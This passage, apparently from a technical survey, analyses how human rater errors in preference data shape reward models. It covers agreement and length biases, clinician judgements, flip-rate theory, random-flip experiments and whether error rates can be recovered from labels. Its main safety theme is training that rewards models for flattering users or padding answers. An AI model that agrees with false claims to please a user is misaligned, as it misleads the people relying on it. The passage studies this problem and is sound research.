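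Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on questions of fact, where choosing the agreeable reply is plainly an error. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "heat and temperature are the same thing", and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why, with five people judging each pair. Most chose the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, which suggests that difficulty and a bias toward agreement combine to produce errors, at least on questions of fact.

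In this experiment, the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply above an explained correction 45% of the time. These rates are for the reward model, not human raters. The agreeable replies were unusually strong, because the researchers had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 candidates.

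The most recent evidence is less alarming. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement, in which a response endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They used a language model to grade responses in three datasets of human preferences: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, where people in five countries choose among four responses. The preferred response was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right. They conclude that this weakens the common explanation that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter.

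The datasets also differ when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, where agreeing would be wrong. In these cases the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel and then votes on the replies is in effect judging their own case, while an annotator recruited for a study of values has less at stake. The bias therefore seems to depend on who does the rating and what they are asked to do, so a flip rate estimated on one dataset may not apply to another.

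The same paper's counts can be used to measure rater error more directly. In at least 80% of pairs in each dataset, both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did, which makes the overall effect look small. The table therefore covers only pairs where one response had the fault, and shows how often that response won. It does the same for the opposite fault, wrongly challenging a valid claim, which the grader also flagged.

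| Dataset | Wrongly agrees with the user | Wrongly challenges the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

If the response with the fault were always the worse one, raters would be making a large directional error, choosing the worse response about half the time or more when it agreed with the user and much less often when it challenged the user. But a response with one of these faults may still be better overall, for instance because it is clearer or more complete. The flags are also unreliable. Three grading models agreed on only 71% to 78% of responses when judging whether agreement with the user was inappropriate, and random grading mistakes pull the shares towards 50%. The individual figures are therefore rough, but the gap between the columns is harder to attribute to these problems because it has the same direction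 in all three datasets.

### Formatting and citations

Of the features in these studies, formatting looks most like a matter of taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several leading open reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human choices, but Skywork pools several datasets, some of which contain pairs that language models helped to produce, so the figures may not reflect human habits alone.

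The edited pairs are better evidence about people. The four reward models in the study strongly favoured the list version of an answer and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, by far the lowest rate for any of the five features, so people evidently like lists too. However, the two versions were supposed to have the same content, so a reader who chooses the list because it is easier to use has made no mistake, except perhaps where an argument needs connected prose. To find error, a study would have to put a false claim in the list and a true one in the paragraph, then count how often readers choose the list.

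Citations are different because they are useful only if they support the claim. Anthropic's 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants reported that crowdworkers preferred responses with broken web links, which meant they were rewarding the appearance of evidence. That is an error if the label is meant to reflect whether the answer can be verified. The paper did not report how often this happened.

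### Clinicians judging medical answers

Most of the raters so far were crowdworkers or members of the public, and experts might be harder to mislead. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included accuracy and harmlessness, and a score of −1 or below counted as a clinically meaningful failure.

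The team mainly argues that the models clinicians preferred were not the safest. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for second-place Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last. These results are a fair warning against treating a preference ranking as a safety ranking, but they don't show that clinicians prefer unsafe models. One figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the paper's table of results gives about −0.06, which is almost no relationship. The models also answered different cases. Some models had to read electrocardiograms, which nearly all of them did badly, while others saw only text.

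A comparison within pairs avoids that problem. For 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who made the choice had also rated both answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no better than the other on harmlessness in 46% of comparisons and on accuracy in 39%. Most of those cases are ties, and choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is sensible. When the clinician rated one answer as safer than the other, they chose it 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure is 97%.

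The team also tested how well different features predict the clinicians' choices, using McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a model no better than chance and approaches 1 for near-perfect prediction. A model with only accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, one with only what the team calls surface features scored 0.588, and one with all the features scored 0.731. The separate scores add up to far more than 0.731, so the two groups of features carry much of the same information. The surface features include completeness and clarity as well as length. In medicine, an answer that leaves out a drug interaction is incomplete and may be dangerous, so calling completeness a surface feature is misleading.

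The length results have a similar problem. Chosen answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, and long answers failed on accuracy 49.6% of the time, compared with 24.1% for short answers. Hard cases probably produce both longer answers and more failures, so these figures don't show that clinicians reward length at the expense of safety. Accuracy failures also rose with the length of the case description, from 23.7% to 38.7%. Raters compare two answers to the same case, and the study does not report whether the longer answer was more often the unsafe one.

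The 93% and 97% may overstate how well clinicians' choices track safety. The same person made the choice and gave the ratings, so the ratings can't reveal a mistake that the person failed to notice. A clinician who is taken in by a polished answer may prefer it and also rate it as accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong prompt. The workers marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although its facts were no less true. Their overall impression had affected a judgement that should have been separate.

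The clinical study is therefore good evidence that preferences reflect much besides safety. It offers little evidence that experts knowingly choose the less safe answer, and it was not designed to detect whether they do so unknowingly. That would require independent clinicians to check and rate each answer.

### Biases that reward models add

Many of the strongest figures in this literature describe reward models or language models used as judges, not people. Models can exaggerate a weak pattern in the labels, so a biased model is not proof of equally biased raters.

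WebGPT's raters favoured the longer answer 55.7% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and had it score sets of eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. If scores and lengths follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, that corresponds to favouring the longer of two answers about 76% of the time. The team traced the increase to the reward model's training, during which its predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. Where the predictions became confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, even when the label favoured the shorter one. Length is easier to learn than correctness, so training amplified the small preference for longer answers in the labels.

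The edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues lead to a similar conclusion. People's choices had an average correlation of −0.12 with the exaggerated features, while a strong reward model's choices had a correlation of +0.36. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. But the trained reward models were close to people on flattery and lists.

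A reward model can learn to reward padding even if every label is right. Suppose that in ordinary data the longer answer is usually the more complete one, and raters choose it for that reason. The model sees few pairs in which the longer answer is not more complete, so it may learn to reward length itself. Correcting labels would not help, because none are wrong. The training data would need more pairs of that kind, which a later section discusses. A reward model's bias is therefore a poor measure of rater error, and some of what people call rater bias is probably a failure of the learner.

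### Two unequal flip rates

The Chatbot Arena figures give a rough idea of how much a pair's two flip rates can differ when raters' errors favor one kind of response. If one response agrees with the user and the other challenges them, the flip rate is 55% when the agreeing response is worse and 26% when it is better. So e1 is 0.26 and e2 is 0.55 when the agreeing response comes first, and the values swap when it comes second.

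If the two responses are equally likely to be better (p = 0.5), about 65% of recorded labels will favour the one that agrees (0.74 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5). If the agreeing response is certainly worse, 55% of labels will still favour it.

Length seems to have a weaker effect. Suppose raters err 20% of the time when the longer answer is better and 31% when it is worse. This matches the 11-point gap that WebGPT would have if length and quality were unrelated. A longer answer that is certainly worse would then still lose 69% of the time. Most raters would choose the worse answer only in close pairs, where the longer answer has between a 39% and a 50% chance of being better.

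These rates can't be constant even for a single feature. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers mostly resisted replies that agreed with easy misconceptions but did worse on hard ones, so the flip rate for wrongly agreeable responses depends on how much the rater knows. The gap between the two flip rates is probably largest on questions that raters cannot check.

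## When can a learner ignore rater errors?

The simplest way to handle rater errors is to train on the recorded labels as if they were all correct. With enough data, this still finds the better response in a pair as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones on that pair. Success therefore depends mostly on how the errors are spread across pairs, which is hard to infer from the overall error rate.

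### Errors that favour neither response

Menon and colleagues proved the main positive result, which applies when the two flip rates for each pair are equal and below one half, even if they vary from pair to pair. Under these conditions, the best classifier, the rule that picks the better response most often, is the same for recorded labels as for clean ones, because the flips never move the recorded probability q across one half.

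A trained model only approximates the best classifier, so they also bounded the cost of falling short. Regret is the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. Picking the wrong response in a pair adds |2p − 1| to the regret on clean labels and |2q − 1| to the regret on recorded labels. With equal flip rates e, the second amount is 1 − 2e times the first. Averaging over all pairs gives

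clean regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2 × largest flip rate)

If no flip rate exceeds 40%, a model within 1 percentage point of the best error rate on recorded labels is within 5 points of the best on clean labels. If the largest flip rate is 45%, the guarantee weakens to 10 points. The result covers Bradley–Terry training because, given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising its loss brings the error rate on recorded labels to the best possible.

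Equal flip rates are a demanding condition. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that the condition is also necessary if nothing is known about the clean labels. Whenever the two rates differ, the errors reverse the majority for some clean probability. If the clean label is certain, the rates can differ as long as each is below one half. A bias towards long answers therefore does not change the result for a pair with a certain winner, provided most raters still recognise that winner, but it can reverse the result for a close pair. If raters choose a wrongly agreeable response more than half the time, as the rough Chatbot Arena figures suggest, neither version of the theorem applies.

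### When the ranking of pairs survives

A developer may also want to rank pairs by how clearly one response beats the other, for example to train only on the clear cases. Rater errors can change this ranking even if, within each pair, raters are equally likely to flip either label. Suppose 90% of clean labels favour the first response in one pair and 70% do in another. If raters err 40% of the time on the first pair and never on the second, the recorded shares are 58% and 70%, so the first pair wrongly appears less clear than the second.

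Menon and colleagues showed that p exceeds a threshold t exactly when q exceeds t + e(1 − 2t), where e is the pair's flip rate. The cutoff for q therefore depends on the flip rate unless t is one half. To find the pairs with p above 0.8, a developer would need a cutoff for q of 0.74 where the flip rate is 10% and 0.62 where it is 30%.

The ranking does survive if the noise peaks near the decision boundary, where p is one half. Menon and colleagues require three things:

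- The flip rates depend only on a score that puts the pairs in the same order as p.
- Neither flip rate rises as p moves away from one half in either direction.
- The difference e1 − e2 never rises as the score rises, which holds automatically if the two rates are equal.

Under these conditions, a pair with a higher p always has a higher q. A bound like the earlier one then limits the ranking errors on clean labels, except that the average of a pair's two flip rates replaces the single rate.

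Menon and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of human raters, who make more mistakes on harder items. It suits matters of taste, where a pair is usually hard because the two responses are about equally good. It suits factual questions less well. If one of two proofs contains a subtle mistake, experts will nearly always prefer the other, so p is close to 1, but raters who cannot follow the proofs may still err almost half the time. The flip rate for that pair is then high, whereas the model requires a low flip rate when p is close to 1.

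Even when the conditions hold, learning can take a lot of data. Menon and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping labels, most often near the boundary. A linear model fitted by least squares classified 94% of test digits correctly with 30% of labels flipped, but 69% with 45% flipped. The Isotron, an algorithm that also learns how the label probability rises with the model's score, classified 96% correctly at the lower noise level and 81% at the higher. The best boundary was the same in every case, so these losses came from limited data and the choice of method.

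### Models that give each response one score

The theorems assume a model class rich enough to represent q for every pair. Menon and colleagues cite earlier work in which even uniform noise left linear classifiers, trained in the standard way, about as accurate as guessing. Large reward models can represent far more about a text than a linear classifier can, but the Bradley–Terry model still limits them because it gives each response a single score, and the differences between scores have to account for every comparison.

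Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 3 and 0. A is technical, so raters err 40% of the time on any pair that includes it, in both directions, but they never err on B against C. A then wins 55% of its recorded comparisons with B and 60% with C, while B wins 95% against C. The majority is right in all three pairs. However, no set of scores fits these shares, because B's larger winning share against C implies that B is better than A, but A wins most of their direct comparisons. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B ahead of A by about 0.4, and more data does not change that.

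A classifier that judged each pair directly could get all three right. So even errors that favour neither response within a pair can lower the score of responses that are hard to judge. This limits how far the theorem for equal flip rates applies to reward models.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure how much of the clean signal remains in the recorded labels of each item. For two labels, their relative signal strength is

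max{(q − ½) / (p − ½), 0}

With equal flip rates, the strength is 1 − 2e, so a flip rate of 20% leaves 0.6 of the signal. If most recorded labels are wrong, the strength is zero. Directional error can raise the strength above 1, for example when p is 0.6 but a bias towards the better response raises q to 0.7.

Their bounds cover every problem in which at most a share ε of items has a strength of κ or less. For two labels, no method that learns from n recorded labels alone can guarantee an average regret below

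ε/2 + a constant × 1/(κ√n)

Plain training means choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels. If the model class contains the best classifier for those labels, plain training guarantees an average regret of at most

ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

up to constant and logarithmic factors, where V measures how flexible the model class is.

The terms with n shrink as data accumulates. Because κ multiplies √n, a learner needs about 1/κ² times as many noisy examples as clean ones for the same guarantee. The factor is about 3 at a flip rate of 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

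The terms with ε do not shrink, and Zhu and colleagues call them irreducible error. Part of ε may come from items whose signal is weak but correct, and a learner can eventually get those right. If very weak signals are assumed to be rare, a refined upper bound has irreducible error only from items where the majority label is wrong.

Plain training is nearly optimal in the worst case because a learner cannot tell from the labels alone whether a 60% majority is right. A method that overruled the majority on some pairs would do better on one dataset and worse on another that looked identical. The remaining factor of two arises because the lower bound also covers a learner that knows which pairs are unreliable but not which way the errors lean. Such a learner could guess at random on those pairs and get half of them right.

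This result applies only to learners with no further information about the errors, so it does not show that noise correction is pointless. It also does not imply that the errors do little harm.

Im and Grigas (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They let ρ be an upper limit on the sum of an item's two flip rates, and proved that, with enough data, plain training has an error rate at most 3ρ above the best in its model class. They also proved that no method can guarantee a regret below ρ/16. They conclude that plain training is optimal unless the learner has clean labels or stronger assumptions, though "optimal" here means only that both bounds grow in proportion to ρ. The bounds are 48 times apart, and the upper one is uninformative once ρ reaches one third, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

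Zhu and colleagues also tested plain training on photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, with about 40% of the labels wrong in the noisiest set. They fitted a linear classifier to features from an image model trained without labels, and the classifier got 95.7% of test images right. They estimated that the most common label was wrong on at most 4% of images. Large networks trained from start to finish on noisy labels did worse because they overfitted the mistakes.

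This success does not carry over directly to preference data. With ten categories, mistakes can spread over nine wrong answers, so the right answer can still be the most common label when most labels are wrong. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so uniform noise leaves no signal when it flips 50% of the labels.

### Two datasets with 25% errors

Suppose two datasets each have 25% wrong labels, and one response in each pair is definitely better. In the first dataset, raters err 25% of the time on every pair. In the second, they err 10% of the time on 70% of pairs and 60% of the time on the other 30%, which also averages 25% (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25). The table shows what a model learns from plain training on unlimited data if it can tell the two groups of pairs apart.

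| Dataset | Wrong labels | Classifier's agreement with new recorded labels | Classifier's error on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate on every pair | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Errors concentrated on 30% of pairs | 25% | 81% | 30% |

In the first dataset, 75% of the labels on every pair favor the correct response, so the classifier makes no mistakes. In the second, the classifier learns the wrong answer on the 30% of pairs where most labels are wrong. It ends up less accurate than the raters because it gets all of those pairs wrong, while 60% of the raters' labels on them are wrong.

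Developers normally check a reward model against held-out labels from the same raters, and this test would also rank the two classifiers the wrong way round. The flawed classifier scores 81% and the perfect one 75%. A perfect classifier would score only 75% on the second dataset too, so selecting models by this test would favour the one that had learned the raters' errors.

The outcome depends on whether the error rate on the difficult pairs is above or below 50%. If better instructions reduced that rate from 60% to 45%, the overall rate would fall only from 25% to 20.5%, but the classifier's error would eventually fall from 30% to zero. The errors also mislead the model only if it can recognise the difficult pairs. If nothing in the text distinguished them, the model could only learn the average preference across all pairs, which is correct. Length and agreement with the user are easy to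 recognise, and the previous section gave evidence that errors concentrate on pairs with such features.

### Correct winners with distorted rewards

Rater errors change the size of the rewards even when every winner is right. For a pair with p = 0.9, the correct reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With a flip rate of 20% in both directions, q is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the fitted gap is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half the correct one.

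The same flip rate shrinks large gaps more than small ones:

| Clean probability | Correct gap | Recorded probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

No fitted gap can exceed 1.39 at this flip rate, however much better one response is. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting model cannot restore the right trade-offs, because the gaps shrink by different factors. If they all shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty.

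The distortion is worse when flip rates vary. In the earlier example with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 40%, the fitted gap is 0.32, while the error-free pair with p = 0.7 keeps its gap of 0.85. A language model trained on these scores would get more than twice as much reward for the smaller improvement. If raters find accuracy harder to judge than tone, training will put too little weight on accuracy even though raters pick the more accurate answer most of the time.

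### Experiments that flip labels at random

Several teams have flipped preference labels at random to test how noise affects training. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four datasets and reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to 55% if it kept 78.9% of that accuracy.

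Newer experiments also found moderate losses in accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the HelpSteer2 labels with arbitrary ones lowered an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so this is equivalent to flipping roughly 25% of the labels. Wu found that flipping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

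Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, warn that 10 points more noise can lower performance by 30 points, but they saw losses that large only above 40% noise, so their finding conflicts with these results less than it seems to. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth, added errors to its preferences, and trained a smaller language model on them with DPO. They measured performance as the trained model's win rate against the starting model. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points reduced the win rate by less than 10 points, and at 45% the trained model still won more than half the time.

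The two sets of results are therefore more consistent than their summaries suggest. Theory also predicts this pattern. As the flip rate rises toward one half, the number of labels needed grows slowly at first and then steeply, so with a fixed amount of data, performance holds up for a while and then collapses.

Some of the remaining difference comes from what each team measured. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while DPO's effect on a language model also depends on the size of the gap. Wu found that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were flipped in a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% in one with 2 billion, while accuracy barely changed. Shen and colleagues likewise found that predicted probabilities moved towards one half long before many of the predicted winners changed.

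Wu, like Shen and colleagues, added flips to labels that already contained errors. If 20% of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of them at random makes 38% wrong. Errors in the held-out test labels also make the measured fall in accuracy smaller than the true fall. If 20% of those labels are wrong at random, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% is measured as a fall from 74% to 68%. Gao and colleagues avoided both problems by using a reward model as the standard for correct labels, but their experiment therefore left out human raters.

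Random flips can still have a systematic effect when data is limited. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips, even though the flips favoured neither long nor short responses. Noise probably makes subtle features harder to learn, so the model relies more on an easy one such as length.

Labels can vary randomly without rater error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model to generate up to 300,000 labels by sampling from Bradley–Terry probabilities. In 33.6% of them, the response with the lower reward won. The quality of the selected answers still improved with more data in roughly the same way as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser. But the clean probability p already includes this variation, so the labels' flip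 rate is zero, and the experiment does not show that a 34% flip rate is harmless.

Some apparent robustness may also come from pretraining. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance with 50% of labels flipped, while the paper's own method performed much better. Labels flipped half the time carry no information about which response is better, so the advantage must come from another source, most likely the pretrained model.

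The same issue arises when models are trained on automatically checked answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, and the loss was measurable when 20% to 30% were wrong. By contrast, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers. Even in the first study, training on entirely wrong answers produced accuracy only 8.6 points lower on a set of mathematics problems than training on correct ones. The models probably had much of the ability before this training.

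None of these random-flip experiments tests the errors that are dangerous in theory. A uniform flip rate below 50% does not change any majority preference, so by the theorem a learner should succeed with enough data. Adding random flips to human labels does not reverse the raters' existing biases, and because the test labels come from the same raters, a model that reproduces those biases is scored as correct. Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, but none of the three favoured a particular kind of response. Their finding that the rate matters more than the type therefore does not extend to directional error.

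Wu flipped a chosen 30% of pairs instead of a random 30%. Flipping the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is surprising, because reversing a clear pair should do more harm than reversing a near-tie. Wu suggests that close pairs supply most of the training signal, but under the Bradley–Terry loss a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient on the scores. The result needs replication, ideally with flips that depend on a recognisable feature, such as length, and with clean test labels.

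## Can the error rates be recovered from the labels alone?

A developer who knew both flip rates for every pair could undo the raters' errors. Rearranging the formula for the recorded probability q gives the clean probability:

p = (q − e2) / (1 − e1 − e2)

With enough data, a flexible model can learn q, but the flip rates may not be identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. If two different sets of clean probabilities and flip rates would produce the same distribution of labels, no amount of data can show which set is right.

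*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data would determine a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. By this definition, ambiguity about a constant added to every reward is harmless, but most ambiguity about rater error is not, because it affects which response should win.

### One label per pair

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) gives the simplest counterexample. Suppose the recorded probability for a pair is 0.7. The first two rows of the table are the paper's example, and the other two rows also fit a recorded probability of 0.7.

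| Clean probability that the first response is better | Flip rate if the first is better | Flip rate if the second is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 10% | 23.3% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 45.5% |

For a given pair of responses, the labels provide one equation with three unknowns, the clean probability that response A is preferred and the two flip rates. If 70% of the labels favour A, every clean probability above 40% fits, even when both flip rates must be below one half. The clean majority could therefore favour either response.

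In real data, most preference pairs have only one label, not a share of 70% as in the example, so a model also has to estimate q from similar pairs. If the developer knew that the first response was certainly better, the flip rate would be 1 − 0.7 = 30%, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the labels.

### A bias towards length or a taste for it

The same problem arises when raters respond to a visible feature. Suppose the chance that they choose A over B is the logistic function of

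r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

where r is the clean reward and b is the strength of a bias towards long answers. Now add c × length to the reward of every response, and subtract c from b. The difference in rewards grows by c times the difference in length, and the bias term shrinks by the same amount. The sum is unchanged for every pair and every value of c, so the labels are the same too.

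For example, suppose A has 400 words and B has 200, and length is measured in hundreds of words. If B's reward is higher by 0.5 and b is 0.5, the sum is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and raters choose A 62% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 0.5 and b is zero, they also choose A 62% of the time. The same labels could therefore come from biased raters when B is better or from raters who have made no mistakes when A is better.

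*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this equivalence for language models that compare answers, and the algebra is the same for people. The paper also checks it on 48 sets of real model judgements. Fixing the bias towards wordy answers at different values and refitting everything else did not change how well the statistical model explained the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

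A program can still output an estimate of the bias, but the estimate comes from its prior assumptions. The usual prior assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so it treats any part of apparent quality that varies with length as bias. This assumption can make results worse. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to score higher. When Xu and colleagues corrected for length, the share of the best summaries they recovered fell from 52% to 43%.

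Human data have the same problem. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of cases, and raters chose it 66.9% of the time. Their choices could reflect quality, length or both. The researchers had raters judge the pairs again with the lengths reversed, but caution that rewriting an answer to a new word count may also change its quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that people may really prefer fuller answers.

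Knowing who gave each label helps only partly. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each rater a separate bias towards a chosen feature. It proves that the votes determine how biased each rater is relative to the others, provided shared comparisons link the raters. The votes don't determine the average bias, because raising everyone's bias by c and lowering the reward for the feature by c leaves every choice probability unchanged. The average is undetermined even in MultiPref, where 227 people gave labels and four judged each pair. To fix the average, the method by default keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model's answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative because the labels can't determine it.

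The overall amount of random error is similarly ambiguous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying all rewards and all rater noise by the same number leaves the choices unchanged. Careful judgements of small differences therefore look the same in the labels as careless judgements of large ones.

Labels are more informative about differences between raters or between ways of presenting a pair. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proves that comparisons can reveal, up to a common scale, how sharply each judge distinguishes good answers from bad and how this changes with the length of the question. A preference for whichever response comes first can also be identified, because the same two responses can be shown in both orders. The labels contain no comparable evidence of a bias that all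 raters share towards a fixed property of a response.

### Three labels per pair

Liu and colleagues proved that three informative labels on the same item are necessary and sufficient to identify its transition matrix, up to swapping the names of the clean labels. The labels must have the same flip rates and be independent of each other given the item and its clean label. A label is informative if its flip rates, e1 and e2, do not sum to 1.

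The proof uses a result that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. Suppose a hidden variable has K possible values, each with a positive probability, and three observed variables are independent given the hidden one. Each observed variable has a table with one row per hidden value, which lists the observed variable's probabilities given that value. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the three ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, the joint distribution of the observed variables determines the tables and the hidden probabilities, apart from the names of the hidden values.

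In a preference pair, the hidden variable is the clean label, which takes two values, so K = 2. Each rater's table is the transition matrix, with rows (1 − e1, e1) and (e2, 1 − e2). Unless e1 + e2 = 1, these rows are linearly independent and the table has rank 2. The ranks of three such tables add up to 6, the minimum the result requires.

Two labels per comparison are too few to recover the error rates. Suppose 70% of clean labels favour the first response and both flip rates are 20%. Two raters will both choose the first response 46% of the time and both choose the second 22% of the time. The shares are almost the same if 80% of clean labels favour the first response and the flip rates are 24.2% for those labels and 7% for the rest, and a tiny adjustment makes the match exact. A third rater distinguishes the two cases, because exactly two of the three raters choose the first response 29.8%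 of the time in one case and 33.7% in the other.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, also require three labels for two classes, but they require 2C − 1 labels for C classes. If raters can also answer "about the same", they would need five labels per pair, while Liu and colleagues would still need three. Liu and colleagues need fewer because they require labels to be informative. Nguyen and colleagues criticise this requirement because it is unclear what it means for a rater. With two classes, however, it only rules out flip rates that add up to 1.

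### Do raters meet the conditions?

Most raters probably give informative labels. Even the rough Chatbot Arena flip rates of 26% and 55% add up to 81%, which is below 100%, so labels with those rates would be informative. Labels from a rater who has no preference and picks at random would be uninformative.

The theorem also requires both clean labels to occur, which is a problem for pairs with a definite right answer. If the first response is verifiably better and raters err 30% of the time, each of the three raters independently picks the first response with probability 70%. The same is true if the second response is better and raters err 70% of the time, or if nobody errs and 70% of people prefer the first response. In that last case each rater has their own clean label, whereas the theorem assumes one clean label that all three are trying to report. The model of Ferrara and colleagues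 also lacks a shared clean label, so four votes per pair cannot determine the average bias.

A learner can create variation in the clean label by pooling pairs, such as all those on medical questions, so that the first response is better in some pairs and worse in others. The theorem then applies to the pool, but only if the flip rates are the same throughout. If some pairs are harder to judge than others, the raters' errors are no longer independent within the pool, because a pair that one rater gets wrong is more likely to be a hard one, and the other raters are then more likely to get it wrong too.

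Biases also make raters' errors dependent. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) observes that independence essentially requires errors to come from mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content. If raters all favour long answers, their errors are independent only among pairs with the same difference in length, and only if nothing else misleads them together. Some shared causes of error may not be visible in the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions change raters' judgements while they label. If the same conditions affected several raters, a learner could not account for this from the responses.

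In the previous section's mixed dataset, raters err 10% of the time on 70% of pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. If the first response is better in half of each group and errors within a group are independent, two raters agree on 82% of the pairs in the first group and 52% in the second, which averages 73%. Raters who erred independently on 16.1% of all pairs would also agree 73% of the time, and three such raters would produce each pattern of labels as often as three raters in the mixed dataset. A method that assumes errors are independent across the whole dataset would therefore fit the data perfectly but estimate an error rate of 16% instead of the true 25%, because it counts shared errors as correct agreement.

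A fourth rater could expose the mistake, because the independent model predicts that four raters will split two against two on 10.9% of pairs, while the true figure is 13.8%. But the developer can't learn from a poor fit which pairs share a cause of error. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, a study of medical tests, recommends deciding in advance which tests depend on each other, ideally from knowledge of how they work. The parallel is close because test results may all depend on how severe a disease is, much as raters' answers depend on how hard a question is.

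The estimates can still be useful when independence is violated. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated error rates but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. This is somewhat reassuring for preference data, although it may not extend to pairs on which most raters are wrong.

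### The swapped labels

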